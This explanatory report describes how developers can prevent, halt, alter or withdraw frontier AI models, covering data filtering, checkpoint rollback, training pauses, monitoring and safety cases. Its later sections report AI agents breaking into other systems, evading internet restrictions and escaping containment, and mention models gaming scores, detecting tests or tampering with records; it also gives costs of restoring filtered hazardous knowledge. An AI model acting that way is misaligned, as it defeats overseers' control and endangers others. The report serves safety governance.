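# Intervention options at each stage of a frontier AI model's lifecycle

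## The stages of a frontier model's life and the kinds of intervention

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current technology can do. Companies develop these models in stages over many months, and what a developer can do about a fault depends heavily on when it finds the fault. During training, it can go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Once staff or customers are using the model, it can restrict how they use it or cut off their access. If it has published the model for download, it can do little about the copies that other people already have.

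All of these actions concern the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that it learns in training. A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, and each weight is the strength of one connection between units. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's state at that moment.

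The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model from the system built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. A developer can therefore tighten a filter or remove web access without changing the weights. However, someone else with a copy of the weights can run them without the filter.

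### From pretraining to published weights

Pretraining is the first and longest training stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. This stage produces a series of checkpoints and ends with a "base model", which has broad knowledge but hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Normally only the engineers who run the training and the researchers who test the checkpoints have access. The developer holds the weights, but some developers rent their computing power, so the files may be stored on another company's machines.

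Post-training covers all the later training that shapes the model's behaviour and skills. One method is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The scores may come from people's preferences between answers, or from an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs. Developers alternate between training and testing, so by this stage there are usually several versions of the model. Some may be more dangerous than the one customers eventually use, because researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. The developer still holds the weights, and access is still mainly limited to researchers and testers. But a model that practises software tasks has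 to run code, so the developer must now also consider what the model itself can access.

That concern grows with internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use a model for real work, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between giving access to the whole company, to certain teams only, and to a few leaders. It adds that other AI systems may be among the users, or the only users. The model may also be able to reach much more than it could in training. Models used by OpenAI's staff can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞.

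The developer still holds all the weights at this point, but it may not know how many versions it has. Stix and colleagues note that some organisations appear to let staff fine-tune base models, which produces variants that are hard to track. The developer also faces less outside pressure to fix problems. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies often make improvements when problems with a public model become visible, but outsiders can learn how an internal model behaves only if the company tells them.

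An API (application programming interface) release makes the model available as a service that runs on machines the developer or its partners control. A customer's software sends requests to the model through the API and receives its answers. Chat apps for the general public work in much the same way. Customers get outputs but not the weights. They may build products on the service, however, and the developer can find it hard to identify the people who use those products. A partner that hosts the model may also have a copy of the weights. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, advise developers to handle such arrangements carefully, because a developer can correct a released model only while it controls access to it.

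Many developers use a staged release, which gives access to a few vetted users first and widens it as evidence comes in. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) gives private trials and pilot projects as examples, and adds that the developer must be willing not to release the model at all if it judges the risk too high. A staged release can have several steps. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, has separate terms for giving a final version to vetted outside parties and for trying a model on a small percentage of a product's ordinary users.

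In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. People with a copy can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do, and can remove its safeguards more easily than an API customer could.

### Why one model can be at several stages at once

In practice, the stages above overlap. Developers test checkpoints long before training ends, and they may give one to staff while training continues. They also keep training a model after its release, usually by fine-tuning, to fix faults and keep it current without repeating pretraining. Some models skip the later stages. Stix and colleagues expect that a growing number of the most capable systems will stay inside the companies that develop them, possibly for as long as they are in use.

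In a hypothetical case, a developer begins an RL run on 1 March and gives its programmers a checkpoint on 1 April while the run continues. On 20 April someone discovers that this checkpoint conceals its own mistakes. The developer now has to do two things: withdraw the checkpoint from the programmers, and stop the run, which has added 19 more days of training on top of the same fault. It first has to know that both copies exist. It is therefore safer to define a stage by how people are using a particular copy of the model than by the model's age.

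### Four kinds of intervention

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorts protective measures by how they work, with separate types for limiting what a model can do, shaping how it behaves, detecting misuse and controlling access. Sorting interventions by what happens to the model is more useful to a developer whose model may already have a fault. This gives four kinds of intervention: preventing, halting, altering, and withdrawing or recalling.

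Preventing means not taking a step, such as including certain material in the training data, starting a run, or releasing a model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that most risk management belongs in the planning phase, before the final training run begins. One of its reasons is that commercial pressure to compromise on safety grows as a release date approaches.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, has one threshold that restricts deployment and a higher one that also applies during development. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*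 treats them as a goal because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

Halting stops something already under way, such as a training run or a live service, but leaves the weights unchanged. The developer can restart it later, and the same fault will remain if the developer has changed nothing in the meantime.

Altering is the broadest kind of intervention because it covers changes to the weights and changes to access. A developer changes the weights when it retrains the model, but this may only hide a problem. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that current safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying abilities in place. Changes to access leave the weights as they are. O'Brien and colleagues list many of them, including blocking particular users, capping requests per hour, filtering outputs, banning high-stakes uses and removing the model's tools. A developer can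 combine them, for example by keeping full access for outside auditors and restricting it for everyone else.

Rollback also counts as altering. It means returning to an earlier checkpoint during training or, in a live service, to an earlier version of the model, which customers may well have used before.

Withdrawal means no longer supplying a model. Recall means getting back or disabling copies that others already hold. People often use the two words interchangeably, and the difference hardly matters for a model behind an API, because customers have no copies. It matters a great deal for open-weight models, because the developer can withdraw a model by taking down its own download page, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released".

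The table gives an example of each kind at each stage.

| Stage | Preventing | Halting | Altering | Withdrawing or recalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Leave dangerous material out of the data | Stop the run | Roll back to an earlier checkpoint | Delete the checkpoints |
| Post-training | Drop a training task that teaches bad habits | Stop the run | Retrain, or roll back | Delete the faulty version |
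| Internal deployment | Keep the model in the test environment | Stop the model's current jobs | Take away some of its tools or users | Remove the model from all staff |
| API release | Do not launch, or launch to fewer users | Suspend the service | Add filters and limits, or restore an older version | End the service for good |
| Open-weight release | Do not publish the weights | Possible only on the developer's own machines | Publish a corrected version, which others may ignore | Take down the download and ask holders to delete their copies |

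### Four questions to ask of each intervention

The interventions in the table differ greatly in who must act, how fast they work, what they cost, and what they fail to undo.

Who must act depends on the stage. A few employees may be enough to intervene in a training run on the developer's own machines. Intervening in a service that partners host also requires the partners' cooperation. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers use contracts to establish in advance their right to restrict a model that customers rely on. Once the weights are public, every holder of a copy would have to act, and the developer may not know who they all are.

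The speed of an intervention is easy to misjudge because the final switch is often the quickest part. Somebody first has to notice the fault and decide to act. In a hypothetical case where a fault goes unnoticed for 14 days and managers argue about it for two more, a switch that works in one minute still takes effect 16 days after the fault began. Automatic triggers can remove much of the delay when a failure is fast and easy to recognise. O'Brien and colleagues also want manual controls for cases that monitoring misses or that need careful thought.

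Intervening can waste computing time and reduce the developer's revenue. A sudden shutdown can break the products that customers have built on a model, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries this could lead to deaths. They also worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model as more products come to depend on it. An intervention may then be possible but go unused.

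### Stopping a model and undoing its effects

People most easily forget to ask what an intervention fails to undo, because a stopped model looks like a solved problem. A model's lasting effects are the consequences of its use that remain after it has been stopped.

Some of them are ordinary and can be repaired. In the hypothetical case of the faulty checkpoint, the code it wrote for the programmers in April is still in the company's software after they lose access to the checkpoint, and a person or another program has to check that code line by line. If some of the code is in the software that trains the next model, the fault may remain after the model that caused it is gone.

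Other effects are harder to undo. A user who has learned something dangerous from a model still knows it after the service closes. Abilities can also pass from one model to another through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Shutting down the teacher does not affect the students, which may belong to somebody else.

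Stopping a model does not undo its lasting effects. Each effect needs its own remedy, and some cannot be remedied. A point of no return is a step after which the developer can no longer realistically restore the earlier situation. Publishing the weights is the clearest example, but a model can also do something irreversible while its weights remain private.

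## Pretraining: choosing the data, testing checkpoints and rolling back

A developer can undo more during pretraining than at any later stage. No customer depends on the model yet, so the developer loses only time and money by going back to an earlier checkpoint. Going back a few days does not remove faults that come from the training data, so the developer has to prevent those when choosing the data, before the run starts.

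### What a checkpoint stores

Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). Software measures the average error, called the loss, and a program called the optimiser then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. A long run can have hundreds of thousands of steps.

Running a model requires only its weights, but resuming training smoothly also requires the optimiser's record of recent updates. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight, one for the direction in which recent batches have pushed it and one for the size of those pushes. Muon, a newer optimiser that *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used for the main parts of its models, keeps only one. A full checkpoint contains the weights, the optimiser's averages, the current step number and the position in the training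 data.

These files are large. In a common arrangement with AdamW, each parameter (another name for a weight) takes up about 14 bytes: 2 for the working copy, 4 for a more precise copy that the optimiser updates, and 4 for each of the two averages. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters therefore takes up 14 terabytes, only 2 of which are the working copy of the weights. A developer that saved a full checkpoint every hour of a 90-day run would need about 30,000 terabytes of storage, compared with about 1,260 for one a day. Deleting old checkpoints saves money but leaves the developer with fewer points to roll back to.

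To restart a run, engineers load the checkpoint onto the chips, restore the optimiser's averages and the step number, and move to the saved position in the data. If they change nothing else, the model trains on the same text in the same order and will probably develop the same fault again, unless a broken machine caused it.

### Rollback as a routine repair

Engineers already use rollback to rescue unstable runs. When Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022, the loss spiked about 20 times. Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not recur. When they trained a different checkpoint on some of the skipped batches, the loss did not spike, so the problem came from the combination of those batches and the model's state at the time.

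Training went less smoothly for Meta's OPT-175B, from the same year. The team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months, largely because of hardware failures. When the loss climbed and stayed high, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model's weights is.

Safety concerns have since interrupted training too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in 2026. But rolling back for safety is harder than rolling back for stability. The PaLM engineers could see the fault on a graph, knew roughly which batches to skip, and found out quickly whether the fix had worked. When a model learns dangerous biology, its loss falls just as it would if the model were learning harmless material. The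 relevant documents may be scattered throughout the data, so skipping a few hundred batches would not keep the knowledge out. After the restart, the developer might have to train for weeks before it could tell whether the ability had come back.

The developer also has to find the last clean checkpoint. If there are 50 daily checkpoints and the fault stays once it has appeared, the developer can test the middle one, rule out half of them, and repeat, which takes at most six tests. This works much less well for an ability that grows gradually, because there is no clear day on which it first appears.

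### What late detection costs

Suppose, for illustration, that a 90-day run costs $300 million, or about $3.3 million a day, and a fault begins on day 41. If the developer finds the fault at the end of day 50 and goes back to the day-40 checkpoint, it loses 10 days of training, worth about $33 million. If the developer finds the fault only after day 90, going back to the same checkpoint loses 50 days, worth about $167 million. Neither figure includes the cost of chips standing idle while people investigate.

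Regular testing can therefore pay for itself. If a round of tests every 10 days costs $500,000, nine rounds cost $4.5 million. Finding the fault on day 50 instead of day 90 saves about $133 million, so the tests save money on average if more than about one run in 30 has such a fault. This calculation leaves out any harm the model might do, which is a reason to test more. It also assumes that the tests would catch the fault, which is doubtful for reasons given below.

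A fault that is in the data from the first day is the most expensive kind, because no checkpoint is free of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) warns that poor data selection may become apparent only at the end of a long run and force the developer to retrain from scratch. In the example, that would cost the full $300 million.

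### How developers filter the data

Data filtering means removing unwanted material from a dataset before training a model on it. Modern datasets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to do nearly all of the filtering.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter. The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on biology that could be misused. The first stage flagged any pretraining document that contained at least two of those terms. About 92% of the documents passed and needed no further checks. A small language model, which the researchers had trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, could then classify the flagged documents by whether they were really about the unwanted subject. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training.

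They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, so the filtered models got as much training as the others. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed every suspect document, about 8% of the pretraining data.

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading tests did not noticeably fall.

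Anthropic's experiment from the same month had a more modest result. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, written instructions on what to flag was the most accurate, but running it over the whole dataset would have cost too much, so the researchers used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, that did nearly as well. When they added the large model as a second check on the small one's choices, the filter stopped working. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents used to compare the methods. Testing only on those documents would have led a developer to choose the wrong filter.

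Filtering the data with the small model lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, because guessing gives 25% and the filter removed about a third of the 8.7 points above that. Since the model had little dangerous knowledge even without filtering, the experiment cannot show how well the filter would work on a model with much more of this knowledge. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly, and the results for mathematics were too noisy to interpret.

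### Finer filters and removable knowledge

Filtering out whole documents removes useful text along with the harmful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead, so that a model can still learn from the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering.

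Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in more distant subjects. It also made the model easier to control. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as an unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

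Either kind of filter produces a single model with fixed gaps in its knowledge, so a developer that wants to give virologists a version without those gaps has to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative that adds a small separate module to the network for each sensitive subject. The training method directs most of what the model learns about virology, for example, into the virology module. The developer can later switch that module off for most users and leave it on for a few. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data.

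Unlike filtering, this would let a developer change its mind after the training run. However, Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too closely tied to general knowledge for either modules or filters to separate them.

### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

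Anyone with the weights can try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model on it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge after training. Chen and colleagues did not test fine-tuning.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would now cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already has suitable text. Its own experiments used models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from sentences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored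 the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model.

Collecting the text may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out that WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to create, and those cover only harmless stand-ins. Good material on real weapons would presumably be harder to collect. But viral protein sequences are in public databases, so this obstacle largely disappears for biological models.

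Glarou and Jaggi tried to make filtering harder to undo by using the filtered-out documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, which made the model worse at predicting it. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone (2.1 million tokens instead of 0.1 million), and the model was hardly any worse at general text. But 2.1 million tokens is still very little compared with the roughly 20 billion used in pretraining.

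These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two teams used different measures. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the filtered model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether their model could answer specialist questions. A developer that wants to rely on "resistance to fine-tuning" has to say which measure it means.

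### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone else supplies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A model with web search could find such a text itself, so the developer also has to control what the model can look up. The ability to use supplied text can also be useful when the model is behind an API, because the developer could keep sensitive documents in a separate database and give only trusted users access.

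Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes emerging evidence that filtering can keep complex science out of a model but not simpler traits such as toxicity. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that this is because precise facts come from few documents, while a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without knowing anything in particular. If they are right, filtering would do little to stop a model from deceiving its users. Chen and colleagues propose removing papers that describe how an AI system might deceive people, but haven't tried it.

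There is little public evidence on how well filtering works in commercial models. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite a later test that found the filtering ineffective. They think the details of a filter may matter a great deal, but companies publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters for weapons-related content as a research priority, and outsiders could at least examine those filters.

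### Testing an unfinished model

Filters fail in ways that are hard to foresee, so a developer needs to test the model during training. Sixteen companies agreed at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training", according to *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025). METR, which evaluates AI models, compared 12 company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that 9 covered when or how often to test.

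The first difficulty is that an unfinished model has not learned to follow instructions. If a tester asks it how to grow a virus, it may continue with more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. The tester can put worked examples in the prompt (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used 16) or fine-tune a copy to answer questions. Even then, a poor result may mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that the tester failed to bring it out. Training also continues during the tests, so in the illustrative run above, a week of careful testing means spending another $23 million on training a model that may be faulty.

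Ordinary test scores can also hide progress. A multiple-choice score changes only when the right answer becomes the model's first choice. If the right answer's probability rises from 2% to 20% but the model still prefers a wrong one at 30%, the score stays the same. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models were too weak for such tests to show whether filtering had worked. Glarou and Jaggi therefore measured the probability that their models gave to the right answer, which shows gradual change. The same method should help with an unfinished model, although a higher probability of a right answer is only weak evidence that the model can carry out a laboratory procedure.

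Finally, a model can gain abilities late in pretraining, since developers often save their best data for the end. *Deep Ignorance* trained its models on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion with a larger share of instructional and specialist text. A test nine tenths of the way through, just before that last phase, could have missed much of what the models learned afterwards.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by comparing models instead of measuring danger directly. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined, the company would monitor the abilities of any new model in pretraining if it could not yet protect an existing model as securely as required. It would pause training if the new model's abilities became comparable to those of the existing one. This method only requires judging which model is more capable, but it can miss a model that is weaker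 overall and more dangerous in one subject.

### What smaller models can predict

Developers usually train small models before a large one, and they can use the results to forecast how the large one will perform. These forecasts are accurate for loss. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that loss falls predictably as developers add data and computing power, but that models sometimes show abilities nobody predicted. Casper and colleagues likewise find no theory that can predict in practice which abilities will emerge.

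Testing a filter only on small models can mislead. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes and found that filtering made no significant difference to predictions about viral mutations in the three smallest, but clearly did in the two largest. A developer that had tested only the small models would have concluded that the filter had no effect on these predictions.

Even the direction of a trend may not carry over. Rathi and Radford found that as their models grew, an attacker needed a smaller share of the original training effort to restore the missing knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for predicting protein sequences. Both teams found that filtering has a stronger effect on larger models, which is encouraging, but their largest models had 1.8 and 3 billion parameters, and a frontier model may have several hundred times as many.

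A forecast is still useful for deciding when to test. If small models suggest that a dangerous ability will appear around day 60, the developer can save extra checkpoints and book its testers for day 50. A reassuring forecast is weaker evidence, because small models completely lack the abilities that matter most.

### Whether pretraining still matters

One objection to this work is that pretraining matters less than it used to. Caputo wrote in early 2025 that leading companies had reportedly been disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs and were getting better results from models that "reason" at length before they answer. He was concerned with laws that identify dangerous models by how much computing power their training used, but the point applies to developers too. If a model gains its most dangerous abilities in later training, carefully chosen pretraining data and checkpoint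 tests that find no problems will protect less than they seem to.

The objection is largely right about skills. A model can become much better at breaking into computers by practising in reinforcement learning, and no test at the end of pretraining can rule that out. The objection is weaker for knowledge, because Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that it is hard to remove afterwards. A biology filter in pretraining therefore still has an effect that later training cannot easily reproduce, provided that the developer also keeps the subject out of the later training data. A developer that filters out virology and then fine-tunes the model on virology papers is doing what an attacker would do to supply the missing knowledge.

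More training after pretraining also makes the final pretraining checkpoint more valuable. If something goes wrong later, the developer can return to that checkpoint and repeat only the training that followed it.

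## Stopping a training run and deciding whether to resume

A developer has to stop the current run before it can return to an earlier checkpoint. In pretraining, engineers simply end the program, and the last checkpoint stays in storage. Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to stop because many copies of the model are running code and using tools at the same time. If engineers stop the weight updates but not inference (running the model to produce output), the model stops learning but its copies can keep acting.

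OpenAI halted training over safety concerns twice in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some RL for two weeks because its models had broken into another company's systems and an upcoming model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because one of them had got around restrictions on internet access.

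### From the alert to the stop

Under rules OpenAI described in August, its monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule makes stopping the default when people are unsure, which is sensible because a mistaken halt is fairly cheap. The illustrative $300 million pretraining run in the previous section cost about $3.3 million a day, so an unnecessary one-hour halt would cost about $140,000.

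In September, an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run went about two hours past the deadline.

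| Step | OpenAI's rule or target | What happened in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up the activity | Within 15 minutes |
| Acknowledgement | Within a set time, or the run pauses automatically (proposed on 28 September) | 3 minutes after the alert |
| Decision | Pause unless the teams can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | The automatic shutdown failed |
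| Stop | Within 35 seconds of an order (reported in November) | By hand, about 2.5 hours after the acknowledgement |
| Investigation, repairs and testing | No fixed limit | Work resumed 11 days after the incident |

日本時事新聞 reports that by November, OpenAI had a system that stops the model output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order. At 50 tokens a second, each copy of a model would produce 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds, compared with 450,000 in two and a half hours, which is enough for several long programs.

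The two times are not directly comparable, because the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, while the two and a half hours include any time people spent noticing that the shutdown had failed and deciding what to do. With the faster switch, the September run could have ended about 19 minutes after the incident began if the person who acknowledged the alert had given the order immediately. If the teams had first used their full 30 minutes to decide, it would have taken more than 45 minutes.

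According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's training jobs are now set to stop automatically, without a human decision, if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. But the September run was also supposed to stop automatically. The best way to find out whether such a mechanism works is to trigger it occasionally on healthy runs. This would set training back only slightly, since each run could continue from its last checkpoint.

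### Finding the cause

Once the run has stopped, the developer has to find out why the model behaved as it did. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases, from 28 September, recommend two kinds of experiment. In an ablation, researchers repeat part of the training with one element left out and see whether the fault disappears. In resampling, they put the model back in the same situation many times and count how often it does the same thing. These experiments involve running the faulty model or training a variant of it, so even a strict halt needs an exception for them.

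They also need good records. Under the guidelines, the company should store transcripts of what its models did in RL, evaluations and internal deployment in a form that nobody can alter. This is partly a precaution against the model itself, which could hide the evidence if it were able to tamper with its own records.

The faulty model may also have affected other models if the developer used it to write their training data or score their answers. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its training process to make all such uses easy to trace, so that staff can remove the effects.

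### Deciding whether to resume

OpenAI made ending the September pause conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and on doing more red-teaming (attacking its own system to look for weaknesses). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes both conditions from the company's incident report.

These conditions concern the training environment more than the model that caused the incident, which might look for another way out of a better environment. OpenAI dealt with that model separately. It abandoned the training run and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model's behaviour in line with its developers' intentions. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the old run had already penalised this kind of escape. Continuing that run with the same penalties would therefore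 have been hard to justify. Whether more training could have repaired the model is a separate question about post-training. Abandoning an RL run does not require repeating pretraining, because the new run can start from the final pretraining checkpoint.

In August, OpenAI decided job by job which work to resume. Immediately after the July incident, it had paused inference in its research clusters for frontier-model jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code. After individual review, some jobs resumed under the new controls and others needed further changes. This takes longer than making a single decision for the whole company, but harmless work can resume without waiting for the most dangerous work to be cleared.

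Neither method can guarantee that the repairs are sufficient. OpenAI spent the August pause strengthening and red-teaming its research environments, and the next incident came about a month after the announcement. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the earlier upgrades were insufficient. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to have to pause again as AI develops. A developer can check that it has closed known gaps, but red-teaming gives only limited evidence about undiscovered ones.

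### What OpenAI paused and what it kept running

Both halts were partial. The two-week pause in August applied to RL on the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold after the two weeks ended, while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

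For Astra, OpenAI paused only those activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. On 18 August a significant number of them were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and the company was moving safety and alignment work first. (Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend.)

The September halt was broader. OpenAI first stopped only the run in which the incident had happened, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as inference with tools. Including inference was important because a finished checkpoint can do as much damage in a test as a model in training can. ChatGPT and the public API kept running, according to 北京商报.

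Developers have good reasons to pause only part of the work. A small training run on a weak model carries much less risk than a large run on a model that is good at hacking, and stopping both would waste resources. Engineers need to run models to test their fixes. Customers also depend on released models, which may be unrelated to the fault.

But a partial pause depends on the developer judging correctly which activities are dangerous. Before August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and large RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not cover all other uses of models with tools. The July incident happened during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI has since required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above the level of one called Sol. For Astra, the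 requirement covers all inference with tools. Such a surprise shows that the developer's view of the risks was wrong, so it has reason to pause more activities than it thinks necessary and then narrow the pause as it learns more.

### What a halt costs

OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no dollar figure. The two pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, and some work, including the largest RL run and many Astra jobs, waited longer.

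If a developer had 100,000 chips that each cost $2 an hour, leaving them all idle would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million over two weeks. A partial pause costs less if the developer can use the chips for something else, such as smaller experiments or serving customers. That may be difficult at short notice, especially if the other work has to move to a more secure environment first.

Monitoring is a continuing cost. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers, or about 20 chips for every 100 running the model, although the share varies a lot between jobs. If all 100,000 chips in the example were used for inference and its monitoring, about 16,700 of them would do the monitoring, at a cost of $0.8 million a day. Over a 90-day run that would be $72 million, slightly more than the cost of the two-week halt. The real cost would be lower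 because some of the chips in an RL run adjust the weights instead of running the model.

A developer needs monitoring to know when to halt, so halting can't replace it. But a company might be tempted to monitor less once a crisis is over, because a pause is temporary while monitoring costs money for as long as the models run.

A company that stops alone may also fall behind its rivals. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has described its decision to pause as a competitive disadvantage and uses this to argue for rules that would apply to several companies at once.

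### A safety case for continuing to train

After an incident, managers have to decide whether training is safe enough to continue, and a safety case gives them a written argument to examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deploying a system, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training. OpenAI now argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier RL run.

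A safety case for training is hard to make because the model changes during the run. Tests at the start are weak evidence about a model that will be much more capable a month later. The safety case therefore has to rely heavily on the safeguards around the model and on a promise to stop the run if those safeguards fail.

The first subject OpenAI wants the documents to cover is the training itself. The developer should check its datasets and scoring systems for anything that could teach bad behaviour, and repair tasks in which a model can get a high score by cheating. It should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, because that would make the other evidence less reliable.

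The documents must also explain how the developer keeps the model inside its test environment, with several layers of protection and continual red-teaming. They must show that monitoring can catch known kinds of misbehaviour and that somebody will respond in time. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time limit, the affected run should pause automatically.

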